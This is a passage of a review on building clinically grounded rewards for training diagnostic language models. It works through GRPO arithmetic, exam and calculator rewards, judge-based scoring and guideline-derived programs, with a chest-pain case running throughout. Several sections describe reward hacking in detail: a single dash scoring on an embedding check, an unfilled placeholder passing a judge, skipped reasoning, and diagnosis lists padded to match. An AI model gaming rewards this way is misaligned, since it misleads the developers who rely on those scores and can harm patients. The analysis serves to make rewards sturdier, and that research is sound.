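# Clinically grounded rewards for training diagnostic language models: how they are built, how they fail, and whether they improve safety

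## Diagnosis as a reinforcement learning problem

A diagnostic language model takes information about a patient and produces the disease that could explain it, or a ranked list of possible diseases, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Developers increasingly train these models by reinforcement learning. In this process, the model answers a case, a scoring procedure turns the answer into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is the model's only information about the purpose of the training. Training should therefore improve the model's medicine if the reward tracks good medicine, but if the reward tracks something that usually accompanies good medicine, training improves that and may or may not improve the medicine too.

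Reinforcement learning was applied to diagnosis before language models were. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, listed automated diagnosis and symptom checking among its medical uses. A typical symptom checker of this kind was a small program that picked questions from a fixed menu of symptoms and earned a reward for naming the right disease at the end. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, trace automated diagnosis more broadly from decision trees to deep networks that each handled one task, and then to general-purpose language models. Of the language-model studies in their review, 278 (over 60%) relied on prompting, which involves no training. Current work draws heavily on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described a reasoning model trained on mathematics, code and logic with simple automatic checks. Several medical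 teams then applied the same method to closed-ended medical questions, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026).

### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with chest pain that began an hour ago. Chest pain accounts for about 10% of emergency visits, and doctors trace only 10 to 20% of these cases to the heart, according to *Advantage of Using of High-Sensitivity Troponin I Compared to Conventional Troponin I*. Acid reflux and sore muscles are common causes. A few causes can kill quickly, including heart attack and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery).

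*How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* (Inoue and Minamino, 2024) describes what a doctor does next. She asks where the pain is, what it feels like, how long it has lasted and what makes it better or worse. She records an electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes. She measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, and preferably measures it again an hour later, because kidney failure or a clot in the lung can also raise it and a single measurement is seldom conclusive. Suppose the man says the pain is sudden and ripping and runs through to his back. The American *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) treats that description as suspicious for a torn aorta (aortic dissection). It puts the probability of dissection above 80% when severe, abrupt pain comes with unequal pulses in the limbs and a widened shadow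 around the heart and great vessels on the chest X-ray.

A developer can present this man's case to a model in two forms. One is a complete case description, usually called a vignette, which already includes his pulses and X-ray, and the model reads it and names the disease. The other is a consultation, where the model starts with "60-year-old man, chest pain for an hour" and has to ask questions, order tests, and decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis.

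Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult published cases into consultations of this sort. The model starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, and a separate language model holds the case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. Nori and colleagues argue that vignettes risk overstating a model's competence because they hide habits such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. The vignette's writer has already decided which findings matter. *DynamicDx* (2026) has a model first describe video frames of a patient and then request history and tests, so researchers can trace a missed diagnosis to either the model's reading of the frames or the evidence it requested.

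The choice of tests can matter a great deal for this man. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection and non-ST-segment elevation*, built two conventional statistical models to tell dissection from a coronary emergency that the ECG often misses. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random dissection patient above a random coronary patient. In the validation group, the model using only bedside facts such as age, pulse pressure and medical history scored 0.823, and the one that also used troponin and D-dimer (a blood marker of clot breakdown) scored 0.980. A language model that reads a vignette is given the D-dimer result, but in a consultation it has to order the test itself.

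### Policy, reward and judge

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a rule for choosing actions. When the model answers a vignette, the whole written answer is one action. In a consultation, each question, each test order and the final diagnosis is a separate action.

*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) formalizes the vignette version for patient records. The policy receives an instruction *i* and a record *x*, then produces reasoning *z* and a final answer *ŷ*. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward *f(ŷ, y)*, where *y* is the diagnosis recorded as correct. The reward function does not take the reasoning *z* as an input.

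The simplest form of *f* is a fixed rule, such as one point if the two strings of text match. It can also be a *reward model*, which is trained to produce the number, or a *judge*, which is a language model that checks an output against a reference answer or a criterion. In *CURE-Med* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 compares the answer with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. Judges handle loose wording far better than string matching does, but they make their own errors. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to judges that write plausible but factually wrong assessments of clinical reasoning.

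An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or action, while a *process reward* scores intermediate steps. For the man with chest pain, an outcome reward gives credit for "aortic dissection", and a process reward might also give credit for comparing the pulses in his two arms. Murphy and Saenz (2026) give the argument for scoring steps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. If a model asks six questions and then chooses the right action, we can't tell from a single final score which question changed the decision and which wasted the patient's time. The drawback of process rewards is that somebody has to decide what each step is worth.

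*Reward shaping*, in the broad sense used here, means adding terms to a basic reward to steer how the policy reaches its answer. (A narrower mathematical theory, which this report discusses in connection with models that ask too few questions, concerns added terms that leave the best policy unchanged.) CURE-Med adds a point for answering entirely in the language of the question and a term for following a prescribed layout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another medical system, Med-U1, which combines correctness with a control on length.

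### One update, with numbers

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same case several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It therefore needs no separate model to estimate the expected reward.

Take the complete description of the man with the torn aorta and let the policy answer four times. A judge gives one point for a diagnosis that matches the reference and nothing otherwise. The average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5, and their standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is also 0.5. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*:

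advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute aortic dissection | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Heart attack | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Clot in the lung | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Tear in the wall of the aorta | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The update makes the two aortic answers more likely and the other two less likely. With an outcome reward, every token (word or word fragment) in an answer, including the reasoning before the diagnosis, gets that answer's advantage. If the fourth answer rested on a misread X-ray and a lucky guess, training reinforces both. To prevent abrupt changes in the policy, the algorithm limits the gain from shifting any token's probability in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

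If only the first answer had been right, the average reward would have been 0.25, and that answer would have had an advantage of about +1.73, against −0.58 for each wrong one. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the case provides no training signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) singles out.

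This is a practical problem in medicine, where a small model may lack the fact it needs. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on medical calculations, one category of which asked for equivalent doses of different drugs. Given twelve attempts per question, the untrained model found a right answer to only about 3% of the training questions in that category. Reinforcement learning alone left its test accuracy there unchanged at 7.5%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate about 2,000 worked examples from all categories, raised that accuracy to 75%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 80%.

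### Why a diagnosis is harder to score than a sum

A mathematics problem with a definite result is easy to mark. DeepSeek-R1's developers had the model put its final answer in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known solution. Diagnoses are harder to mark this way, partly because they are worded loosely, but also for more serious reasons.

Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", two labels for a heart-valve infection that could lead doctors to the same treatment. If one were the reference answer, string matching would mark the other wrong. Their judge instead scores each diagnosis on a five-point scale written by physicians and passes those scoring 4 or higher. A score of 4 means the patient's care would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's pass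 or fail decision on five, and they thought the judge was too strict on four of those. This is good agreement, but experts had already worked out and published the answers to these cases.

In ordinary care, the reference diagnosis may be wrong. Ban and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which doctors had misdiagnosed 562 of 1,663 aortic dissections (33.8%), most often as acute coronary syndrome, the family of conditions that includes heart attacks. Those errors could be counted only because someone later caught them. A record that closes before the correction keeps the wrong label, and evidence on patient records is needed to establish how often that happens.

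A right-or-wrong reward also ignores how serious an error is. In the table above, "heart attack" and "clot in the lung" both got −1. But the standard early treatment for a coronary emergency includes two drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping, and Ban and colleagues warn that this treatment can be fatal in a patient with a torn aorta. Mistaking reflux for a sore muscle does the patient very little harm by comparison, yet it gets the same penalty.

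A low base rate can hide dangerous errors in an average reward. If only 10 to 20% of chest pain comes from the heart, a policy that answers "not cardiac" to everyone gets an average reward of 0.8 to 0.9 on that question while missing every heart attack. For comparison, Inoue and Minamino report that emergency departments in California failed to diagnose more than 2% of Medicare patients with heart attacks and sent them home, against a goal of under 1%. Designers can weight errors by their consequences, as in a severity-aware symptom checker from 2022, but someone has to choose the weights.

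Finally, a model can reach the right answer by an unsafe process. Murphy and Saenz point out that a correct medication decision may depend on whether someone first checked kidney function, allergies or interacting drugs. A policy that renews a prescription without checking kidney function still receives full reward whenever that function is normal. Similarly, a policy that recommends emergency treatment for the man with chest pain after a single question may be right about him but wrong about the next patient who gives the same answer.

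### Where the signal comes from

A reward is clinically grounded if its signal comes from expert medical knowledge or clinical data, regardless of the reward's quality.

Knowledge-derived signals come from expert guidelines or checklists of good practice. Gulati and colleagues recommend that a clinician record and review an ECG within ten minutes for every patient with acute chest pain, and that emergency staff measure troponin as soon as possible when they suspect a coronary cause. A developer could award a point for following each recommendation, even when nobody knows the patient's final diagnosis. But it is difficult to translate recommendations into rewards accurately. Under the same guideline, low-risk patients do not need urgent testing for coronary disease, so awarding a point for each cardiac test would push the policy away from the guideline.

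Data-derived signals come from existing answers, either the diagnosis in a patient's record or the key to an examination. Lin and colleagues' reward, which compares the model's answer with a stored label, is one example. This kind of reward scales easily because nobody has to write criteria for each case, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the stored answers. Exam keys fit this category slightly less well because experts wrote them. We can still treat them as data because the training algorithm receives only the letter of the correct option, without the expert's reasons for it.

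### Reward hacking and rewards that were wrong from the start

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose, or that damage that purpose. For example, if a judge gives a point whenever the reference diagnosis appears anywhere in the answer, a policy can learn to list twenty diseases for every patient. Nori and colleagues use a scale that prevents this particular exploit by lowering the score to 3, a failing score, when an unrelated diagnosis appears next to the correct one.

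A *misspecified* reward is a different fault, in which training works as designed but toward a wrong target. If the man's record wrongly lists acute coronary syndrome as the diagnosis, the correct answer, "aortic dissection", scores zero and "acute coronary syndrome" scores one.

One way to tell a misspecified reward from a hackable one is to score the answer a good clinician would give. If that answer scores poorly, the reward was wrong from the start and needs better labels or weights. If it scores well but a worthless answer scores just as well, the reward is open to hacking and needs a stricter check. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. For example, a penalty for each question, meant to discourage needless tests, can be set so high that stopping early is the best-scoring policy, and then the problem is the size of the penalty.

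Rule-based rewards avoid the errors that a learned reward model picks up in training, but policies can still exploit what the rules don't check. DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Lin and colleagues go further and call rule-based rewards "immune to reward hacking", but Murphy and Saenz's results contradict this. They scored policies with deterministic rules in three simulated clinical tasks, and outcome-only GRPO often raised the average reward while the policies committed too early or failed on rare, high-risk cases. The simulations were small and synthetic, so they don't show how common the problem is in larger systems.

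## Rewarding the right answer to exam questions

The simplest clinically grounded reward comes from medical exams. The model reads a multiple-choice question, picks an option and gets one point if it matches the answer key. *Med-RLVR* (2025), an early test of this design, trained a model with 3 billion parameters. That model did as well as one trained by supervised fine-tuning on questions like those in the training set, and scored 8 percentage points higher on questions from elsewhere.

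A model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right, and training reinforces those lucky guesses too. The options also give the model candidate diagnoses. If a question about the man with chest pain lists aortic dissection as one of four options, the model never has to generate that diagnosis itself.

*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by removing the answer options. The researchers began with 192,000 questions from two standard collections, MedQA (American licensing exams) and MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams). They discarded questions that were short, ambiguous or easy enough for three small models to answer, and GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions with one correct answer. About 40,000 questions remained.

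Training had two stages. In the first, GPT-4o attempted each question and backtracked, checked its work or tried another approach whenever a judge (also GPT-4o) rejected its answer. The model being trained then learned to imitate the successful searches. The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that, unlike GRPO, trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0.

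The 8-billion-parameter version started from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its average score on seven medical and biological tests rose from 55.4 to 59.8 after the first stage and to 63.9 after the second. *Med-R3* (2025) later used a similar conversion and added rare-disease cases.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) retested the 8-billion-parameter model alongside the original Llama under identical conditions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, with less favorable results. The model beat Llama by 3 to 6 points on MedQA and MedMCQA, which had supplied its training questions, but scored 66.0% to Llama's 69.5% on DDXPlus, a dataset built for automatic diagnosis. This is a single comparison by a team with a competing method, but DDXPlus is the test closest to diagnosis, and the exam training seems to have slightly lowered the model's score on it.

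### Answers that a program can compute

Medical calculations come closest to the mathematics problems for which this kind of training works best. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a program that picks a clinical formula or scoring scale, draws random values for its inputs, writes them out as patient information and computes the answer. The reward is 1 if the model's final number matches and 0 otherwise. Answers to formulas can be off by up to 1%, so for a person who weighs 80 kg and stands 1.75 m tall, any body mass index from about 25.9 to 26.4 receives the reward.

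After training on this program's cases, a model with 32 billion parameters improved from 25.4% to 40.8% on a test of 709 calculations. A model seven times larger scored 31.1% without this training. A 7-billion-parameter model gained much less, from 13.1% to 15.6%, and its training also included 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems, so the medical cases may not account for all of its gain. Small models may produce too few right answers to reinforce, the same problem Lin and colleagues found with drug doses.

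The reward is exact, but the patients are artificial. The program supplies the needed values with their units, whereas in a real chart they are scattered through pages of notes. Mao and colleagues name realistic free-text records as the next step. The approach also covers only questions that have a formula, which excludes diagnoses such as aortic dissection that no calculator can derive from a man's description of his pain.

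### Free-text answers and the judges that mark them

When the answer is a phrase, the reward depends on deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. In *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards*, Qiu, Ting and colleagues considered both language-model judges and Jaccard similarity, which takes very little compute. It divides the number of words two answers share by the number of different words in both together, so it can score a wrong answer above a reasonable paraphrase. Against the reference "acute aortic dissection", the answer "no acute aortic dissection" scores 0.75, while "tear in the main artery" scores 0. They hypothesized that mixing in multiple-choice questions, whose reward is unambiguous, would steady training on the noisier free-text ones.

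Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, combined several imperfect checks instead. Their model answers questions about medical images, and its reward has four parts, each worth 1 or 0:

- A small language model judges whether the answer matches the reference.
- An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together, checks whether the two answers are similar enough.
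- A rule checks the layout.
- Another rule checks whether the model has named the type of image correctly, such as X-ray or CT.

The first two checks were both easy to fool. When a question asked what an arrow pointed to and the reference answer was "renal artery", the embedding check gave full marks to a single dash. When the reference answer was "lung", the judge accepted a sentence that still contained the placeholder "insert your answer here". MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), an article from the developers' university, reports that when training used only one of the two signals, the model learned to score points instead of giving useful answers.

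The developers then compared reward designs on the same base model:

| Reward used in training | Text questions | Image questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding check only | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge only | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding check | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| All signals | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

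On text questions, every reward with a single correctness signal made the model perform worse than it did without training. Mullappilly and colleagues used a version of each model from before reward hacking began, so these figures are favourable to the rewards.

Combining the signals helps, but not enough. The published weights are roughly 0.51 for the judge, 0.34 for the embedding check, 0.10 for layout and 0.05 for the image type. A genuine but wrong answer with the right layout and image type scores about 0.15. The dash, with the same layout and image type, scores about 0.49, which is less than the 1.0 for a correct answer but much more than the genuine attempt. A policy that doesn't know the answer would therefore learn to write a dash. The developers closed this gap with a filter that cancels the embedding reward for very short answers and for answers made mostly of punctuation. The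 filter doesn't catch the unfilled placeholder, which is long and made of ordinary words. Neither the filter nor the combined reward stops a judge from passing a diagnosis that is too vague to act on.

### Penalties for badly formatted reasoning

Models trained with exam rewards can also exploit them through how they present their reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) targets two such exploits that had appeared in *Med-RLVR*. The model was supposed to reason inside one pair of tags and put the letter of its answer inside another. In the first exploit, the model skips the reasoning. Asked how to treat a man's itchy, watery eyes, it wrote one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops in the reasoning space and then gave the letter. In the second, which is fairly mild, the model reasons step by step but does so outside the tags.

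Their reward subtracts a penalty for each:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is what a successful exploit produces. The answer penalty uses an embedding model to compare the reasoning with giveaway phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

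Suppose the model gives the right letter after a one-line "reasoning" with a similarity of 0.7. Its reward is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, while careful reasoning that ends in the wrong letter earns 0. Skipping the reasoning therefore lowers the reward, but a policy that can reach the right letter without it still scores well.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 MedQA questions. They tested them on 200 more MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam. Each cell gives accuracy first and then the share of responses that showed either exploit:

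| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro health |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.32 |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 0.42 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.57 |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.45 |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.20 |

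The penalties worked well for Qwen, though its results varied widely (0.40 ± 0.3). Untrained Qwen scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its improvement probably came from learning to produce a readable answer. For Llama, the penalties halved the exploit rate on familiar questions, but it remained above the untrained model's. On unfamiliar questions, the penalized Llama had the lowest accuracy and the highest exploit rate of the three versions.

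Tarek and Beheshti measured the exploit rate with the same phrase list and word count that they used for the penalties, so a policy that learned to avoid those phrases without reasoning any better would also get a low rate.

The paper's other evaluations are weak evidence about medicine. Fifteen raters with college degrees but no clinical training compared responses from the penalized Llama and the untrained one, mainly on format. They preferred the penalized model 74 times, the untrained one 25 times, and both or neither 51 times. The ratio of preferences is about three to one, although the paper's text claims more than five to one. Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's MedGemma, also scored 50 responses, but their scores for reasoning quality were almost uncorrelated (0.055 for the penalized model).

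Such judges can miss errors, as in one response that MedGemma rated as compliant overall. The question described a confused man with very little bicarbonate (the blood's main buffer against acid) and a normal salicylate (aspirin) level. The model diagnosed salicylate poisoning anyway, recommended giving him ethanol, and assumed he was already receiving an antidote that the question never mentions.

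Nothing in these experiments suggests that better-formatted reasoning is better medical reasoning. A consistent layout does help a doctor find the reasoning and check it. But the penalties don't depend on whether the reasoning is true, just as a plain outcome reward does nothing to discourage a model from inventing a citation. *Med-R1* (2025) found that, on medical images, reinforcement learning without written step-by-step reasoning could beat approaches that relied heavily on it, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

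### Rewards without an answer key

Some developers have tried training without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each unlabelled test question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This has worked well in mathematics, but Fan and colleagues found that on medical multiple-choice questions it made the model's answers more alike without making the most common answer more accurate.

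They traced the failure to the small number of options. Suppose the model answers the question about the man with chest pain eight times and gives the right answer, aortic dissection, only twice. In free text, the six wrong answers might be three heart attacks, a clot in the lung, reflux and a sore muscle. "Heart attack" is the most common answer, so those three wrong answers get a reward and the other three get nothing. If the question offers only a few options, all six wrong answers may be "heart attack", and training reinforces every one of them. To check this explanation, the team changed only the format of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose steadily with free-text answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

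Their alternative, PROSE, scores the reasoning instead of agreement. Med-PRM, a medical process reward model, gives each step a probability of being correct, and the response's reward is the lowest of these. A response with no readable final answer gets zero. Taking the minimum prevents easy steps from hiding a bad one. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their mean is 0.67. Adding seven easy steps that score 0.95 raises the mean to 0.87, while the minimum stays at 0.2. When Fan and colleagues trained with the mean, the reward rose to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, the reward levelled off around 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

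Across four datasets, PROSE raised Llama 3.1's average accuracy from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for majority voting. On DDXPlus, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 85.8%. In these runs, the model trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The version trained only on MedQA better indicates how PROSE would perform on new patients, and its accuracy on DDXPlus rose from 65.7% to 72.3%. PROSE can work without an answer key only because Med-PRM supplies the medical knowledge, so its gains depend on the quality of Med-PRM's judgments.

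Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, removed the medical knowledge as well. Their reward for an answer of *n* words is the sum of:

- *n*/50, up to a maximum of 1;
- the number of different words divided by *n*;
- 0.3 if the answer contains a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark;
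- −0.3 if it has fewer than five words.

Under this formula, "Go to the emergency department now." and "Stay at home and rest today." both score 1.42. "Call an ambulance now." scores 1.08 because it is too short. This reward was wrong from the start, in the sense used earlier, because it gives a low score to a good clinician's most urgent advice.

Mishra and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 150 updates on 2,000 medical prompts. Its average answer grew from 34 tokens to 63, and from 2.1 sentences to 4.6. They describe its answers to five sample questions as better organized and clearer about when to seek emergency care. They did not test accuracy or have a clinician grade the answers, and they call the reward "completely unaware of medical correctness and safety". They suggest that the answers stayed sensible because the original model already knew enough medicine.

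### When guessing pays

Exam rewards also never reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, and better judges can't fix this. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, then answering has an expected reward of *p*, the model's chance of being right, and abstaining has 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward, however small *p* is. Chen and colleagues' reward has the same effect. It gives 0.1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.9*p*, while declining to answer can't earn more than 0.1.

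The remedy is to subtract a penalty *k* for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which exceeds zero only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

The model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* = 1, or more than 75% sure if *k* = 3. A penalty of 1/3 exactly cancels the benefit of blind guessing among four options.

Suppose a GRPO group has one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. Without a penalty, the abstention and the wrong answers all get an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages them equally. With *k* = 3, the rewards are 1, 0, −3 and −3, and the abstention's advantage rises to +0.70, compared with +1.26 for the right answer and −0.98 for each wrong one.

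But a high penalty can make the model refuse too often. Chen and colleagues' smaller model answered 72.6% of MedQA questions correctly. With *k* = 3, answering every question would give it an average score of about −0.1 per question, so it would score better by refusing them all. The penalty is only useful if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Abstaining can also harm patients. If the model declines to diagnose the man with the torn aorta and nobody else examines him, he may die. A designer can give abstention its own value *a*, which moves the threshold to (*k* + *a*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3 and *a* = −1, the model should answer once it is more than 50% sure. Ideally, *k* and *a* would both depend on the case, with a larger penalty where a wrong diagnosis leads to dangerous treatment.

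A finer approach has the model state its confidence *c* and rewards it for being calibrated, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. One suitable reward is 1 − (*c* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.76 if it states 60% and only 0.60 if it states 100%. On its own, however, this reward also gives the maximum score to a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence. Adding a point for a right answer fixes this. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability *p* of being right, the expected reward becomes 1 + *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The rewards used by Chen and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, Mullappilly and colleagues, and Tarek and Beheshti contain no calibration term, and none gives an abstention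 a higher reward than a well-formatted wrong answer.

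## Rewards built from clinical guidelines

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that experts draw up from the available evidence, usually for one disease or symptom. Most recommendations specify what to do for patients with certain findings. Such a recommendation applies to every patient with those findings, whereas an exam key gives the right option for a single invented patient. A developer who turns the recommendation into a reward can therefore generate and mark as many cases as training requires.

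Some guideline recommendations rest on much better evidence than others. CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* describes one about giving antibiotics before a patient with probable sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection) reaches hospital. It applies only to patients who screen positive, have low blood pressure and face a delay of at least an hour before a hospital can assess them. The recommendation is conditional, and the certainty of the evidence is very low.

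Developers turn guidelines into rewards in two ways. They can write a recommendation as a program that computes the correct decision, or they can have a reward model check each step of the policy's reasoning against retrieved guideline text.

### Turning a recommendation into a program

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote programs based on 841 guideline documents, selected from 37,970. Of the 841, 607 came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and 234 from PubMed. They used only American sources because recommendations vary between countries. When several documents covered the same subject and patient group, they kept the newest.

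A language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from these documents. Removing near-duplicates and candidates without a concrete condition and action left 3,796. Each became a decision tree, and a language model checked that every branch led to an output and that the guideline supported every variable. The 2,800 trees that passed became short Python programs, of which 2,793 ran properly and matched their trees.

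The signs of aortic dissection in Gulati and colleagues' chest-pain guideline can illustrate the process. As a program, they might become:

```
def dissection(abrupt_pain, unequal_pulses, wide_shadow):
    if abrupt_pain and unequal_pulses and wide_shadow:
        return "highly likely"
    return "not established"
```

The program can now label any patient a developer invents. For a factual question, Shen and colleagues choose a value for every input, run the program and ask the model for the output. They sample inputs so that the questions cover every condition in the tree and "no diagnosis" doesn't dominate the answers, because a policy could otherwise score well by never diagnosing anything.

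A counterfactual question hides one input and changes another. For example, the prompt might give the man's abrupt pain, his widened X-ray shadow and the program's output, "highly likely", but leave out his pulses. The model must work out what the output would be if the X-ray were normal. It first has to infer that his pulses were unequal, because the program could not otherwise have returned "highly likely". It then applies the rule again with a normal X-ray, which gives "not established".

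The counterfactual reward is 1 only if the model names the intended hidden value, that value reproduces the original output, and the new output is correct. The second condition is redundant because the intended value always reproduces the original output. The first can be unfair. If the man's original X-ray was normal, the program returns "not established" whether or not his pulses were equal. A model asked about a widened shadow might reasonably infer equal pulses and still score zero.

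Shen and colleagues also created a shortcut by discarding the 788 scenarios (out of 7,993) where the change made no difference to the output. A policy could learn that the output always changes, pick the other output and work backwards to the hidden value. The team built and tested this reward but left it out of their final model.

### What training on the programs achieved

The final model, MedGuideX, started from Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of question, with worked explanations from a language model. GRPO then trained the model on the 4,963 factual questions, with 24 answers per question. An answer earned 1 if it matched the program's output, 0 if it didn't and −1 if its format was invalid. This is an outcome reward, so a policy that reaches "highly likely" without mentioning the man's pulses still earns 1.

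None of the four tests supplied training questions. Besides MedQA, they are MedCaseReasoning (published case reports), MIMIC-CDM-FI (hospital records of four abdominal diseases) and ER-Reason (emergency department records). The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA | MIMIC-CDM-FI | ER-Reason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.7 | 73.2 | 81.6 | 25.7 | 53.3 |
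| With retrieved guideline text | 31.9 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on guideline text | 28.9 | 65.0 | 78.4 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| Programs plus a judge of reasoning | 37.7 | 75.7 | 83.4 | 27.8 | 56.2 |
| MedGuideX-9B | 41.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 28.7 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.0 | 55.0 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 33.7 | 65.3 |

Training on the guidelines' wording made the model worse, but training on questions generated from the same kind of material improved it. The gains of 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning and 6.9 points on MedQA are probably slightly inflated, because Shen and colleagues also used those two tests to choose their training recipe. The gains of 3.6 and 3.0 points on the hospital tests are a fairer measure of the improvement.

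The comparison with a judge suggests that adding one judge-scored term to the reward did harm, though Shen and colleagues present it as evidence that programs supervise a model more precisely than judges do. By their description, the added term rewarded reasoning that agreed with a retrieved recommendation. The judged version started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same questions and still earned a point for matching the program, so the comparison doesn't show how a judge would perform on its own.

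Shen and colleagues varied the data and the training stages in an ablation, and found that mixed questions worked best for fine-tuning and factual questions for reinforcement learning. They suspect that factual questions work better in reinforcement learning because these questions resemble the tests more closely. The flaws in the counterfactual reward may also have contributed.

Across the four tests, MedGuideX corrected 325 of the original model's wrong answers but missed 93 questions that the original had answered correctly, 55 of them in MedCaseReasoning.

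Two physicians also compared MedGuideX's explanations with GPT-5.0's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They judged MedGuideX's reasoning more complete in 36 of 40 comparisons and GPT-5.0's in 3, but the two were nearly tied on clarity (17 to 16). GPT-5.0's explanation in one published example is only three sentences long, so length may account for some of the difference in completeness. Because the study included only correct diagnoses, it can't show whether MedGuideX's errors are easier or harder for a doctor to spot.

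### Checking every inference in a sepsis prediction

A reward could also check each intermediate result. In *Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) applied such checks for Sepsis-3, the consensus definition of sepsis. They trained with supervised fine-tuning and used the checks only in evaluation, but the checks could also supply a process reward.

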